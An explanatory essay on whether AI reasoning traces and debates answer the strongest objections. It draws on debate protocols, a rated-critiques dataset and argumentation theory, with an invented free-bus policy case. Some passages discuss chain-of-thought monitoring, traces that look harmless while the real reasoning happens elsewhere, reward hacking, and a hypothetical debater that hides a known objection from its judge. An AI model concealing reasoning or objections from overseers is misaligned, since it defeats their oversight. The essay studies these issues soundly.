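# Do AI reasoning traces and debates answer the strongest objections to their conclusions?

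## Reasoning traces, debates and the question of objections

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes while working towards an answer. In an AI debate, two such models argue over an answer, and a person or another model judges the exchange. Researchers use the arguments recorded in traces and debates to check conclusions that they could not easily check unaided. How well this works depends largely on how the record treats objections, which are reasons to reject a conclusion, one of its premises, or the step from premises to conclusion. A text can address many objections and still miss the one that would have refuted its conclusion.

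### What a reasoning trace is

Reasoning traces "really are just text", as the software developer Ronacher writes in *What Is Reasoning* (2026). The model writes a marker that opens a scratch area, then its working, then a second marker, and then the answer addressed to the reader. Software looks for the markers and sends the working and the answer to different places. Because each new word depends on all the text so far, the model can draw on the working when it writes the answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who use the company's Claude models, gives an example in which a user wants the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The working, in summary, is a note to use Euclid's algorithm and three lines of division, ending at 21. The answer sets out the method for the reader under a heading.

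Models did not always write out their reasoning unprompted. Lilian Weng recounts in *Why We Think* (2025) that researchers experimented with "scratchpads" for intermediate steps in 2021, and that the term "chain of thought" followed in 2022. She adds that people found that simply telling a model to think step by step helped with mathematics. Developers train reasoning models to write a trace before answering, whether or not the user asks for one.

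The Chinese company DeepSeek published its recipe for such training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. The model wrote sixteen attempts at each question, each with a trace and a final answer. A program rewarded attempts whose answer matched the known solution or whose code passed tests, and added a reward for putting the trace between the right tags. The training procedure then subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divided the difference by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of the sixteen attempts are right, a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one 0, and all sixteen are formatted correctly. Each right attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the model becomes more likely to write text like that in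 the four right attempts.

That reward did not score the content of the reasoning. Training reinforced passages in which the model raises a difficulty and works through it only if attempts with such passages reached the right answer more often. Partway through training, the model did begin to write "wait" and go back over its own steps. But a program can't check the answer to a question such as whether a city should drop its bus fares. For general questions, DeepSeek used reward models, which score a response by how well it is likely to suit human preferences. In the finished DeepSeek-R1, the helpfulness score covered only the text addressed to the user, while the harmlessness score also covered the trace. Neither score directly measured whether the trace had addressed the strongest objection to its conclusion.

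*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes the structure of the resulting traces. The model defines the problem, breaks it into parts to reach an interim answer, goes over the problem again, often several times, and then settles on a final answer. An objection to the interim answer is likely to appear in these repeated passes, if it appears at all. An ordinary model that shows its steps tends to follow one approach to the end and stop there.

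Most users never see the raw reasoning trace. Anthropic offers no setting that returns it; programmers get either nothing or a summary written by a different model. OpenAI has a similar policy, and its guide *Reasoning models* includes an example about the capital of France. In the summary, the model considers adding a hint of the city's charm but decides to keep the answer brief. The visible answer is a single sentence naming Paris. A consideration can therefore come up in the reasoning without appearing in the answer. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do let users read the trace itself.

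### What happens in a debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. Two models answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, and may be told to favour the side that "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one model can improve its chance of winning only by reducing the other's. Neither model is rewarded for balance as such, but each can gain a good deal by finding the flaw in the other's case. The proposal relies on the assumption that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

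Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped reading at any of these points might feel sure of the answer and be wrong, so the exchange continues until one side believes it can say nothing more to change the judge's mind, and resigns.

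A transcript of this kind leaves out a great deal by design. Nobody mentions Bali's beaches or how pleasant Alaska is in summer. Irving and colleagues expect well-trained debaters to follow a single line of argument, each making the best move available, and a debater that abandons its line for a new one loses. One short path is then evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments, much as a single game of Go between two strong players is evidence about which first move was better. This inference depends on the debaters being strong. If Bob failed to find the best objection to Alaska, the judge can't learn anything about Alaska from the objection's absence.

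Later researchers changed the rules in ways that affect how one should read a transcript. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, hand each debater a statement to defend, one true and one false, so one side always argues for a falsehood. Both sides write at the same time, for three turns of at most 100 words each. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, assign no positions. A proposer works out its own answer and defends it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge rules on the proposer's answer alone. (Elasky and colleagues also separate this from a different procedure that goes by the name of debate, in which several models discuss a question and then vote. That procedure has no judge to persuade.)

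When debate is used to train a model, the judge's verdict becomes the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) have one model play both roles on mathematics problems. The proposer writes a solution and the critic writes a critique. In a longer version, the proposer then replies to the critic's objections in a rebuttal. A weaker model judges the exchange eight times. The proposer's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic receives the remainder, so six favourable verdicts give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic or proposer loses points if its critique or rebuttal exceeds a word limit, set at 50, 100 or 150 words.

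In this set-up, each side writes a trace before it speaks, but neither the judge nor the opponent sees it. If the proposer finds an objection while writing its trace and doesn't disclose it, the objection stays out of the debate unless the critic also finds it. The judge rules on whether the proposer's final answer is correct rather than on the quality of the reasoning, so a proposer with a right answer can get the full reward after a weak rebuttal, as long as the judge still believes the answer is correct.

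To find out what a critic contributes, researchers need a comparison without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) introduced consultancy, in which one model argues for its answer before a judge and no critic replies. In the original form, the experimenters assign the answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may question the consultant. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compares this with open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the consultancy judge. If the model leaves out an objection, the person has to think of it.

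### An invented case: free buses

Suppose that a city council asks a model whether to abolish bus fares. The model writes a long trace and concludes that the city should make its buses free. Its reasons are that free travel would leave riders better off, poorer riders especially, and that it would draw people out of their cars. A transport planner on the council's staff reads the recommendation and writes down three objections:

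- Objection A: lost fares would force cuts in service, and riders value service more than price.
- Objection B: the new riders would be people who now walk, not people who now drive.
- Objection C: staff would need retraining.

The trace answers C fully. Drivers and inspectors would need half a day of instruction, the bus company already sets aside more than that each year, and the cost is close to nothing. The trace answers B only in part. It acknowledges that some walkers would take the bus and includes the claim that drivers who face high parking charges would switch too, but it gives no reason to expect many drivers to do so. It does not answer A, because it contains nothing about what would happen to the timetable once the fare money had gone.

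If the planner is right about A, the policy harms the riders it was meant to help, whereas being right about C would hardly weaken the recommendation, since the city can retrain its staff. The trace raises two objections and replies to both, and its reply about training is conclusive, so a hurried reader would think the work was careful.

### Raised, answered, and did it matter?

Asking whether a model dealt with the strongest objection combines three questions: whether that objection appears in the text, whether the text answers it, and whether the answer affected the conclusion.

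If A is the strongest of the three objections, the free-bus trace leaves the strongest one unanswered, because A never comes up. If the trace had granted that some people will worry about service cuts and then immediately said that the benefits are clear, it would have raised A without answering it. If it had gone on to find a national grant that replaces the lost fares for ten years, it would also have answered a good part of A, provided the grant exists. A trace can also contain the material for a reply to A without stating A as an objection, for example if it works through the city's transport budget and lists the grant among the revenues.

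It is harder to tell whether the answer to an objection affected the conclusion, because a successful rebuttal leaves the conclusion unchanged. The test is what the model would have recommended if the rebuttal had failed, for example if it had looked for the grant and found none. If it would then have recommended keeping fares, or free travel only for poorer residents, the conclusion depended on the rebuttal. If it would still have recommended free buses and found something else to write about A, the rebuttal did not affect the conclusion, even if it was sound. (This is one aspect of faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reports what produced the model's answer.) An objection can also affect a conclusion without appearing in the text. If the visible answer recommends free buses "outside the rush hour" but the trace never mentions the rush hour, the restriction may come from an objection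 about cost that the model did not write down.

In a debate, an objection can affect the judge's verdict or the models' answers. Under the 2018 rules, the debaters state their answers before the arguing starts, so an objection can only influence the judge during the debate. The answers change later, if at all, as training on many verdicts changes the model. A critic who raises C against the free-bus proposal gives the proposer an easy reply and quite possibly the verdict. Raising A works better, but the judge may still accept a fluent reply that doesn't address the timetable, or may have decided before reading any of the debate.

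These distinctions matter in practice because people now use traces to monitor AI systems. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), overseers typically have one AI agent review another's actions along with the reasoning text it uses to plan them. OpenAI's safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, depend on being able to monitor its models, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) acknowledges that the company has so far relied partly on chains of thought for this. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why that is reasonable up to a point. On hard enough tasks, current models have to use the trace as working memory, so some of the real reasoning must pass through it, and on easier tasks they often write their reasoning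 out anyway. Korbak and colleagues also warn that traces are incomplete and can look harmless while the reasoning that matters happens elsewhere in the model. This problem may be growing. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports safety researchers' view that OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text.

A council that only wants to decide whether to make the buses free needs only the first two questions. It can judge the arguments on their merits, and a sound reply to A is sound whatever part it played in producing the recommendation. But the council cannot weigh an objection it has never heard of, and the readers who need the model's help are those who don't know enough about bus finance to notice that A is missing. The question of effect matters most to someone checking the model rather than the policy. If the council plans to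 put forty more proposals to the same model, a rebuttal that made no difference to the bus recommendation gives no assurance about the next proposal, where the objection may be fatal and the model may write an equally fluent reply.

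## What makes an objection the strongest

Objection A, about service cuts, threatens the free-bus recommendation far more than objection C, about retraining. To rank objections, a reader has to judge how much the conclusion depends on the point each one attacks and how well the attack succeeds.

### Where an objection can strike

The philosopher John Pollock developed an influential account of how one reason can defeat another. In *Justification and Defeat*, he separates conclusive reasons, which logically entail their conclusions, from prima facie reasons, which only create a presumption in favour of them. Nearly every reason in a policy argument is prima facie. A "rebutting defeater" is a reason to deny the conclusion, not a reply to an objection. An "undercutting defeater" attacks the link between the reason and the conclusion. For example, if a vase looks red, that is a reason to think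 it is red. Someone who then learns that a red lamp is shining on it loses that reason but gains no reason to think the vase is white, because red things also look red under red light.

An objection can attack an argument's conclusion, its inference, or one of its premises. Neither of Pollock's two definitions mentions premises. *Pollock’s Conception of Defeasible Reasoning and the Criticism of Arguments* (2020) argues that the two definitions leave out some important ways of attacking an argument.

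Suppose the free-bus trace supports its claim about drivers by citing another town, where car traffic fell after the council abolished fares. A critic who cites traffic counts to argue that traffic did not fall is attacking a premise. A critic who points out that the town opened a tram line in the same year is attacking the inference, since traffic may have fallen because of the trams. A critic who cites a survey in which hardly any of this city's drivers would switch to a free bus is attacking the conclusion directly. These objections need different replies. Repeating traffic counts to show that traffic fell would not answer the tram objection, because that critic does not dispute the fall.

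Philosophers disagree about how deeply the two kinds of defeater differ. Scott Sturgeon argues that an undercutting defeater works only in combination with beliefs about what the conclusion is based on, whereas a rebutting defeater works alone. Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects this. If Sturgeon is right, whether the tram objection weakens a model's conclusion depends partly on whether the model relied on the other town, which the trace may not reliably show.

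None of this settles which objection is strongest, because an attack on an obscure step in the inference can be fatal to an argument even when attacks on its conclusion are weak.

### Centrality, strength and weight

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines the centrality and strength of a critique as numbers. The critique responds to a position, which is a text that asserts or argues for something, and both definitions assume a reader who at first finds the position completely convincing. The critique has centrality c if fully refuting the points it attacks would lower the reader's confidence in the position from 1 to 1 − c. It has strength s if it actually lowers the reader's confidence in those points from 1 to 1 − s. The weight of the critique is c × s, which is the proportion of the position that it refutes. A critique with a weight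 of 0.25 should leave the reader a quarter less confident in the position.

Their scoring guide includes an example in which someone argues that Z follows if either X or Y is true, that each has an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z is therefore 75% likely. If a critic refutes X completely, only Y is left and Z falls to 50%. Z has lost 25 of its 75 points, so the centrality of X is 1/3. If the critic only halves the probability of X, to 25%, the chance that both X and Y are false is 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%, and Z falls to 62.5%. This drop is a sixth of the original 75%, which matches the formula's result of 1/3 × 1/2.

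The same case shows that adding up the weights of several objections doesn't give their combined effect. Refuting either X or Y alone has a weight of 1/3, but refuting both leaves nothing of the argument for Z.

For the buses, a planner might come up with figures like these, which are invented:

| Objection | Centrality | Strength | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lost fares would force service cuts | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
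| B: new riders would be walkers, not drivers | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| C: staff would need retraining | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 |

A and C are equally strong here, since staff probably would need retraining and lost fares probably would lead to cuts. They differ only in how central they are.

Cooper and colleagues give a purer example of an objection that is strong but peripheral. Against the position that an AI which remembers everything is potentially very dangerous, a critic describes a harmless agent that remembers a great deal. This refutes the claim that such an agent must be dangerous, but the position was only that it could be. An objection can also be central but weak, if it attacks the point on which the whole position depends and fails to refute it.

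Critics can't evade the definitions by combining objections. If a critique attacks a central claim and a minor one but refutes only the minor one, raters must give it a very low strength, because its centrality came from the claim it failed to refute. But a critique that is nine-tenths wrong and contains one correct argument generally gets the same weight as that argument would get alone.

The scoring guide has raters read a position fairly literally, which causes trouble when the guide is applied to advice. If an author says only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another, the objection that it elects more extremists has a centrality of zero, because the author never said the system was better overall. By the same rule, if a trace concluded only that "free buses would attract more riders", every objection about money would have a centrality of zero. But a council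 deciding whether to make buses free needs the strongest objection to doing so, which may be much stronger than any objection to the trace's stated conclusion.

### The rated-arguments dataset

Cooper and colleagues built their dataset to measure how well models handle what they call conceptual questions. These questions have no accessible correct answer and no agreed method for finding one, but people can make progress on them by considering arguments. They include most of philosophy. The dataset, dated September 2025 and posted in July 2026, contains 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, AI safety and politics. Most of the positions come from books, magazines, blogs and forums. Models wrote 478 of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated all but five of the 951, and five colleagues together added 512 more ratings. Rating a short position and critique took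 about 5 to 15 minutes.

The raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven criteria:

- Centrality: how much the position depends on the points under attack.
- Strength: how far the critique refutes those points.
- Correctness: what proportion of the critique is true.
- Clarity: whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down what the critic means.
- Dead weight: how much of the text contributes nothing to the argument.
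- Single issue: whether the critic sticks to one point.
- Overall: a score that starts from strength times centrality, with adjustments for insight, precision, errors and padding.

A critique's correctness doesn't determine its weight. A critique made up of true but irrelevant remarks scores 1 for correctness and has no weight, and one that refutes its target may still include a false statement. Clarity is on the list partly because of obfuscated arguments, which are so tangled that nobody can find the flaw in them.

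Although the raters scored strength and centrality separately, Cooper and colleagues use only the product of the two when they compare raters or test models, because critics rarely spell out which claim they are attacking. One critique in the dataset responds to a text in favour of approval voting, in which voters may vote for as many candidates as they like. The text includes the claim that voters can express their preferences without thinking strategically. The critic replies that someone who likes A and B almost equally and hates C still has to guess who is likely to win before deciding whether to vote for B. Cooper gave this critique a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, while Lukas Finnveden gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are close, at 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave the critique 0.35 overall. Cooper seems to have had a broader target claim in mind, against which the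 critique was less successful.

The team had models generate many critiques, had its best model judges rate them all, and picked out those on which the judges disagreed. It also added some that the best judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly, and then chose the final set by hand. As a result, the dataset is full of critiques that models find hard to assess, and a model's error rate on it is probably higher than on ordinary objections.

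### Two critiques of the same argument

One example in the dataset shows how alike a worthless objection and a decisive one can look. The position is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible. It runs as follows:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
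3. So Bertie morally ought to marry her.

Two of the critics begin with the same sentence, granting that the argument is logically valid but denying that it gets from "is" to "ought". One argues that Premise 1 already contains an "ought". The other argues that Premise 2 is really a moral claim, because the argument works only if that premise includes the rule that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do.

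All three raters gave both critiques a centrality of 1. The attempt fails if either premise is itself a moral claim. But they gave the critique of Premise 1 a strength of 0, 0 and 0.1, and all gave the critique of Premise 2 a strength of 1. Premise 1 only reports what somebody believes. A person could accept that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to rob a bank without thinking that he ought to. But anyone who accepts Premise 2 has to accept that all of Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs are true.

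Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9 for strength and 0.9 overall, one of its largest mistakes on the dataset. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Premise 1 is "grammatically descriptive" and describes what someone believes, which is exactly why the critique fails. But in the same sentence it asserted that the premise "smuggles in normative content", and it then called this a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues consider this failure, a wrong verdict reached without much thought, fairly typical. Showing models a few worked examples first made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some but not all of these mistakes.

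### How well models judge critiques

To score models, Cooper and colleagues took pairs of critiques of the same position and checked whether the model's overall ratings put them in the same order as Emery Cooper's. The loss is zero if the order matches, the difference between the human ratings if the model reverses it, and half that difference if the model rates the two equally. Ranking a 0.43 above a 0.45 therefore gives a loss of only 0.02, while ranking a worthless critique above a perfect one gives a loss of 1. They then averaged the losses within each position and across positions.

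GPT-5 had the lowest error of the models tested, at 0.080, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.090. Random ratings scored 0.173. Random ratings should produce half the maximum error on average, so a judge who reversed every pair would score about 0.35. GPT-5's error was therefore a little under a quarter of the maximum. The two lowest-ranked models, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, did no better than chance.

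Letting a model write a reasoning trace before its reply, known as "thinking" mode, made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1 improved slightly, from 0.090 to 0.086, Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed at 0.111. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this mode mainly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and that the skill doesn't carry over. I would not read the result as evidence that written reasoning is useless for judging objections.

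The standard prompt already told every model to think step by step, so the comparison was between ordinary written reasoning and specially trained reasoning.

These models are all from 2025, and later ones do better. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an error of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 with written reasoning and 0.065 without it. The test was small and used a different selection of critiques, so these figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's 0.080, but the reasoning did seem to help here.

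The dataset has also grown. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called LMCA with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the human ratings are noisy, a perfect judge would score only about 85, and in August 2026 the best models were still well below that. The 73.6 that Claude Opus 5 scored is for the whole index, which also includes tests of logical consistency and decision theory. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on LMCA before the model's release, and Anthropic's system card for the model includes METR's finding that its performance there was "subexpert".

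All these scores share a weakness that Cooper and colleagues acknowledge. The model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong, so a judge could score quite well by recognising who wrote each critique. The human raters didn't see the source of a critique either, but they could often guess when a model had written it. Few positions have a good mix of strong and weak critiques, which also makes the rankings noisy.

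### Merit, persuasiveness and popularity

An objection's strength on the merits is different from its power to persuade. Researchers can measure persuasion by the flip rate, which is how many readers or models switch their answer after an objection. The flip rate is useful, but a confident tone can raise it. Under the scoring guide, "X is wrong" and "X may not hold" have the same strength if the same reasons follow.

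This difference can mislead models when they act as judges. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* examines critiques that the human expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before any extra training, the open-weight model Qwen 3.6-27B gave 29% of the model-written critiques a score of at least 0.9, against 10% of the human-written ones. Fluent, confident prose may have raised the scores, but the gap may also reflect the researchers' deliberate inclusion of bad critiques that model judges had scored highly. After training on the expert ratings, the model gave none of the critiques 0.9 or more. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so the model had not simply memorised the phrasing, although it could still be relying on cues that survive a paraphrase.

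An objection's popularity is separate from its strength. The guide gives zero strength to the objection that most philosophers reject dualism, the view that mind and matter are distinct, unless the critic also supplies an argument against dualism. Retraining might be the most common complaint at the council's public meeting and still have a weight of 0.07. The council may need to answer it for political reasons, but that wouldn't make it a better reason to keep the fares. Popular opinion counts only when a critic claims that something is intuitive. Raters then combine their own sense of it with a guess about what the average person would find intuitive.

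### Is strength just a matter of opinion?

If nobody knows whether utilitarianism is true, it is fair to ask how anyone can know that an objection to it has a strength of 0.7. A sceptic will suspect that raters just give high marks to objections against views they dislike.

Cooper and colleagues reply that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise total welfare. Bob can object that it clashes with our intuitions about trolley cases, where saving several people means killing one, or that it breaks down when welfare is infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the first objection is more central and the second harder to dispute, and that the second becomes almost irrelevant if Alice has limited her theory to finite cases. Philosophy textbooks depend on similar agreement when they cover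 unresolved debates by teaching the arguments that both sides consider important.

The ratings give this reply some support. Over 209 critiques, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Emery Cooper's by an average of 0.139, and GPT-5's differed from Cooper's by 0.208, on a measure in which the overall score counts for half. In a more careful test, at least four people independently rated each of 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours discussing them, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Individual raters started 0.081 to 0.127 away from the group's eventual average and ended 0.058 to 0.069 away. People who talk for that long may converge for many reasons, so the figures from before the discussion are better evidence. The stronger evidence is that raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was correct came to agree closely about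 its strength.

The raters did not always agree on how to score an objection. One position was that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critic compared a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth, and said it is odd to call only the second one unfree to walk. The four raters scored the strength of this objection at 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83, and after discussing it they still disagreed about how compelling the comparison was. Another position was that the state should force every district to match the country's ethnic proportions, and the critic replied that people have a right to choose where they live. The overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because the raters couldn't agree on how far anyone proposing such a policy must already have considered that right.

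More often, the problem was that raters had read the position or the critique differently. Background knowledge also caused problems, because an objection that looks strong at first may seem much weaker to someone who knows the standard replies. Cooper and colleagues accept that rating arguments reduces subjectivity without removing it, and that other raters might have produced different results. The choice of raters matters here because they were a handful of people who worked closely together, and one of them supplied nearly two-thirds of the ratings.

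Raters also found it much harder to choose scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 than scores near the ends of the scale, and sometimes could find no concrete reason for a difference of less than 0.3. Scores therefore can't always identify the strongest objection to a text. If the planner puts A at 0.63 and C at 0.07, a model that discusses only C has clearly missed the more important objection. But if two objections score 0.50 and 0.45, another careful rater might well reverse their order, so it would be unfair to fault a trace for answering one rather than the other.

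## When an objection counts as answered

Once the objections to free buses are ranked, the planner still has to decide what would count as answering them. The free-bus trace contains nothing about service cuts, the strongest of the three. Philosophers disagree about whether such a gap makes an argument bad or only less persuasive.

### Johnson's dialectical tier

Logic textbooks usually define an argument as a set of premises offered in support of a conclusion. In *More on arguers and their dialectical obligations*, the philosopher Ralph Johnson (1999) thinks this is generally not enough. He calls the premises and conclusion the "illative core" and adds a "dialectical tier", in which the arguer deals with objections and rival positions. In *Commentary on Govier* (Johnson, 1997), he compares an argument without this tier to a two-storey house missing its second storey. He presents the full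 structure as an ideal, however, rather than a definition every argument must meet.

Aikin (2018), in *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal*, sets out Johnson's reasoning as two premises and a conclusion:

1. An argument must be an exercise in manifest rationality.
2. An argument is manifestly rational only if it has a dialectical tier.
3. So an argument must have a dialectical tier.

Reasoning is manifestly rational if it is rational and the people it addresses can see that it is. Johnson asks for this because he thinks the main purpose of argument is to persuade people rationally, which requires that they see why they should accept the conclusion. People argue about matters in dispute, so a sensible audience knows that objections exist and will "rightly not be persuaded" until it sees that the arguer can handle them.

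Critics dispute both premises. Jonathan Adler argues that an argument only has to be rational, and that making its rationality plain to everyone is worthwhile but optional. Because time is limited, an arguer with good reason to think an objection fails may dismiss it without explaining why. Amy Ohler, like Liang and Xie, disputes the link between being rational and replying to objections, on the grounds that answering misguided objections takes effort without improving the original argument.

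Aikin answers these critics by separating two ways an argument can succeed. If an expert knows that a listener's worry is groundless, her argument may be good without a reply, and replying may waste her time. But the listener doesn't know the worry is groundless, so he would be irrational to accept the conclusion until he found out, and her silence looks like dogmatism to him. The council is in the listener's position, because it can't tell whether a model left out service cuts because the objection fails or because it never came up. Adler still has a point about the burden of replying, since a trace that replied at length to every poor objection would be harder to check.

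### Govier's regress

The philosopher Trudy Govier (1997), in *Arguing Forever?*, thinks that Johnson is on to something important. She cites Deanna Kuhn's interviews with 160 people about the causes of unemployment, failure at school and prisoners' return to crime, in which half could not state an objection to their own view. But she also saw that a reply to an objection is itself an argument. In 1997 she only suggested that this might lead to a regress, and in a 1999 book she pressed the point. Aikin lays it out in four steps:

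1. Every argument must have a dialectical tier.
2. A dialectical tier consists of arguments, or contains them.
3. So every dialectical tier must have a dialectical tier of its own.
4. So every argument has infinitely many dialectical tiers.

If a model replies to the objection about service cuts by citing a national grant, someone can object that the grant might end. If the model replies that the law guarantees the grant for ten years, someone can object that parliaments can repeal laws. Nobody can answer every objection if each reply can raise a new one, so Johnson's requirement seems to make good arguments impossible.

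Govier considered solving this problem by requiring arguers to answer objections to their main argument but not to their replies. She found this unsatisfactory because a reply that looks cogent may still face serious objections. Johnson instead separates writing an argument from revising it. While writing, arguers have to address the objections that their audience would reasonably expect them to address. (Researchers who grade written arguments call a similar standard global sufficiency.) Once the argument is public, they have to address the objections that people actually make. This limits the work at each stage, but the replies are still arguments, and Johnson doesn't claim to have resolved the problem.

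Others look to the theory of knowledge, where the same regress arises for reasons in general. Some philosophers hold that certain reasons, such as direct experiences, need no further argument, while others hold that a coherent body of theory can support itself. Aikin also considers accepting that every finite argument is incomplete. On this view, people stop because they are tired or the audience agrees, and they promise to continue if more questions arise. *Epistemic and dialectical regress* (2009) defends the demanding view that every assertion requires a defence when challenged, and denies that the resulting regress is worrying. One reason to agree is that people make only finitely many challenges in any given period. The planner can therefore object that the trace stops before reaching service cuts, but not merely that it stops somewhere.

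### Which objections need a reply

Govier distinguishes an Exhaustive Case from a Good Case. Someone has made an Exhaustive Case at a given time if they have a cogent main argument and have fairly stated and dealt with every objection and alternative position raised by then. A new objection is enough to end its exhaustiveness. A Good Case has to meet the same standard only for significant objections and alternatives. For Govier, an objection's significance depends partly on whether it would refute the position or wreck the argument if it were correct, and partly on whether the audience takes it seriously. She thinks the arguer should reply even to a silly objection if the audience seems to find it important.

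Johnson distrusts the appeal to the audience because its members may disagree about which objections matter, and there may be worthwhile objections that none of them has heard of. Objection A is an example if nobody on the council knows much about bus finance.

In his 1999 paper, Johnson calls an objection serious if the objector supports it with a line of argument, it is strong, and it targets a crucial premise. The last two conditions are close to the two factors in an objection's weight, except that Johnson counts an objection as strong if it creates the *appearance* that the argument is wrong. Requiring a supporting argument is reasonable between colleagues, but it would let a model ignore objections it should answer. For example, a planner who only asks "what about the timetable?" has not argued for anything, but a capable model could work out the objection for itself.

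Johnson adds that arguers who know of a serious objection have to deal with it even if nobody else has raised it. He mentions Bertrand Russell, who said that a criticism by Wittgenstein had "paralyzed" him. A debater that finds a serious objection in its private trace and keeps it from the judge fails this requirement, even if the critic never notices it.

Govier later proposed a simple minimum for practical use, which is to find one alternative position, one objection to the conclusion and one objection to the argument, and respond carefully to each. Johnson (2007), in *Anticipating Objections as a Way of Coping With Dissensus*, complains that this ignores how strong the objections are. A model could meet this minimum with easy ones. Johnson asks instead for accuracy (stating the objection faithfully), adequacy (giving a good argument against it) and appropriateness (choosing the right objections).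 He does not find the result rationally satisfying if the arguer leaves out an important and well-known objection, however well they reply to several others. The free-bus trace handles the retraining objection accurately and adequately, but it fails on appropriateness.

### Six ways to respond

Johnson gives an example of an inadequate reply. The philosopher John Searle held that utterances have "illocutionary forces", such as the force of a promise or a warning. L. Jonathan Cohen argued in detail that these forces do not exist. Searle replied in a footnote that Cohen's conclusion "seems unwarranted" but gave no grounds there. At the other extreme, Descartes filled a book with objections to his *Meditations* and his replies to them.

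Writing textbooks list a few ways to respond to an objection. Macmillan's *Responding to Objections and Alternatives* lists acknowledging, conceding and refuting, and K-State Libraries' *Responding to Arguments* includes conceding a point and then stressing others that outweigh it. Six responses are worth distinguishing when judging traces and debates. The examples are invented.

| Response | Example | When it answers the objection |
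|---|---|---|
| Refuting it | "Fares bring in 2% of the budget, so losing them wouldn't force cuts." | The reply gives good reason to reject the objection |
| Attacking its relevance | "Drivers need retraining this year whatever happens to fares." | The recommendation really doesn't depend on the point |
| Conceding and narrowing | "Losing all fares would force cuts, so make only evening buses free." | The narrower conclusion escapes the objection and replaces the old one |
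| Conceding and outweighing | "Few drivers would switch, but the gain to poorer riders justifies the cost." | There is good reason to believe the comparison |
| Deflecting | "Service matters, and the new buses will be cleaner." | Never |
| Ignoring | The text contains nothing about service cuts. | Never |

Johnson points out that arguers need new material to refute an objection. They can't just repeat their premises, because the objector has already questioned the argument built on them. If they want to show that the argument holds as it stands, the new material also can't contradict those premises or substantially change the argument.

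Aikin distinguishes replies that restore the original support for a conclusion from replies that support it on new grounds. In the earlier example, a critic objects that traffic fell in the other town because a tram line opened. If the trams started running only after traffic had fallen, the model can point this out, and the original evidence is as good as before. If they started earlier, the model might cite another town that abolished fares, has no trams and also saw traffic fall. Either reply defends the claim about drivers, but after the second, the claim rests on the new town instead of the original evidence.

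Narrowing the conclusion is a legitimate response, and Govier criticises Johnson's early account for leaving it out. But it means the objection succeeded against the original conclusion. A reader commenting on Daily Nous' *How Philosophers Respond to Objections* notes that the modified claim is easier to defend because it is partly weaker. The reader of a trace therefore needs to check whether the final answer keeps the narrower claim. If a model writes midway that free travel is affordable only in the evening and then recommends free buses all day, it has not answered the objection.

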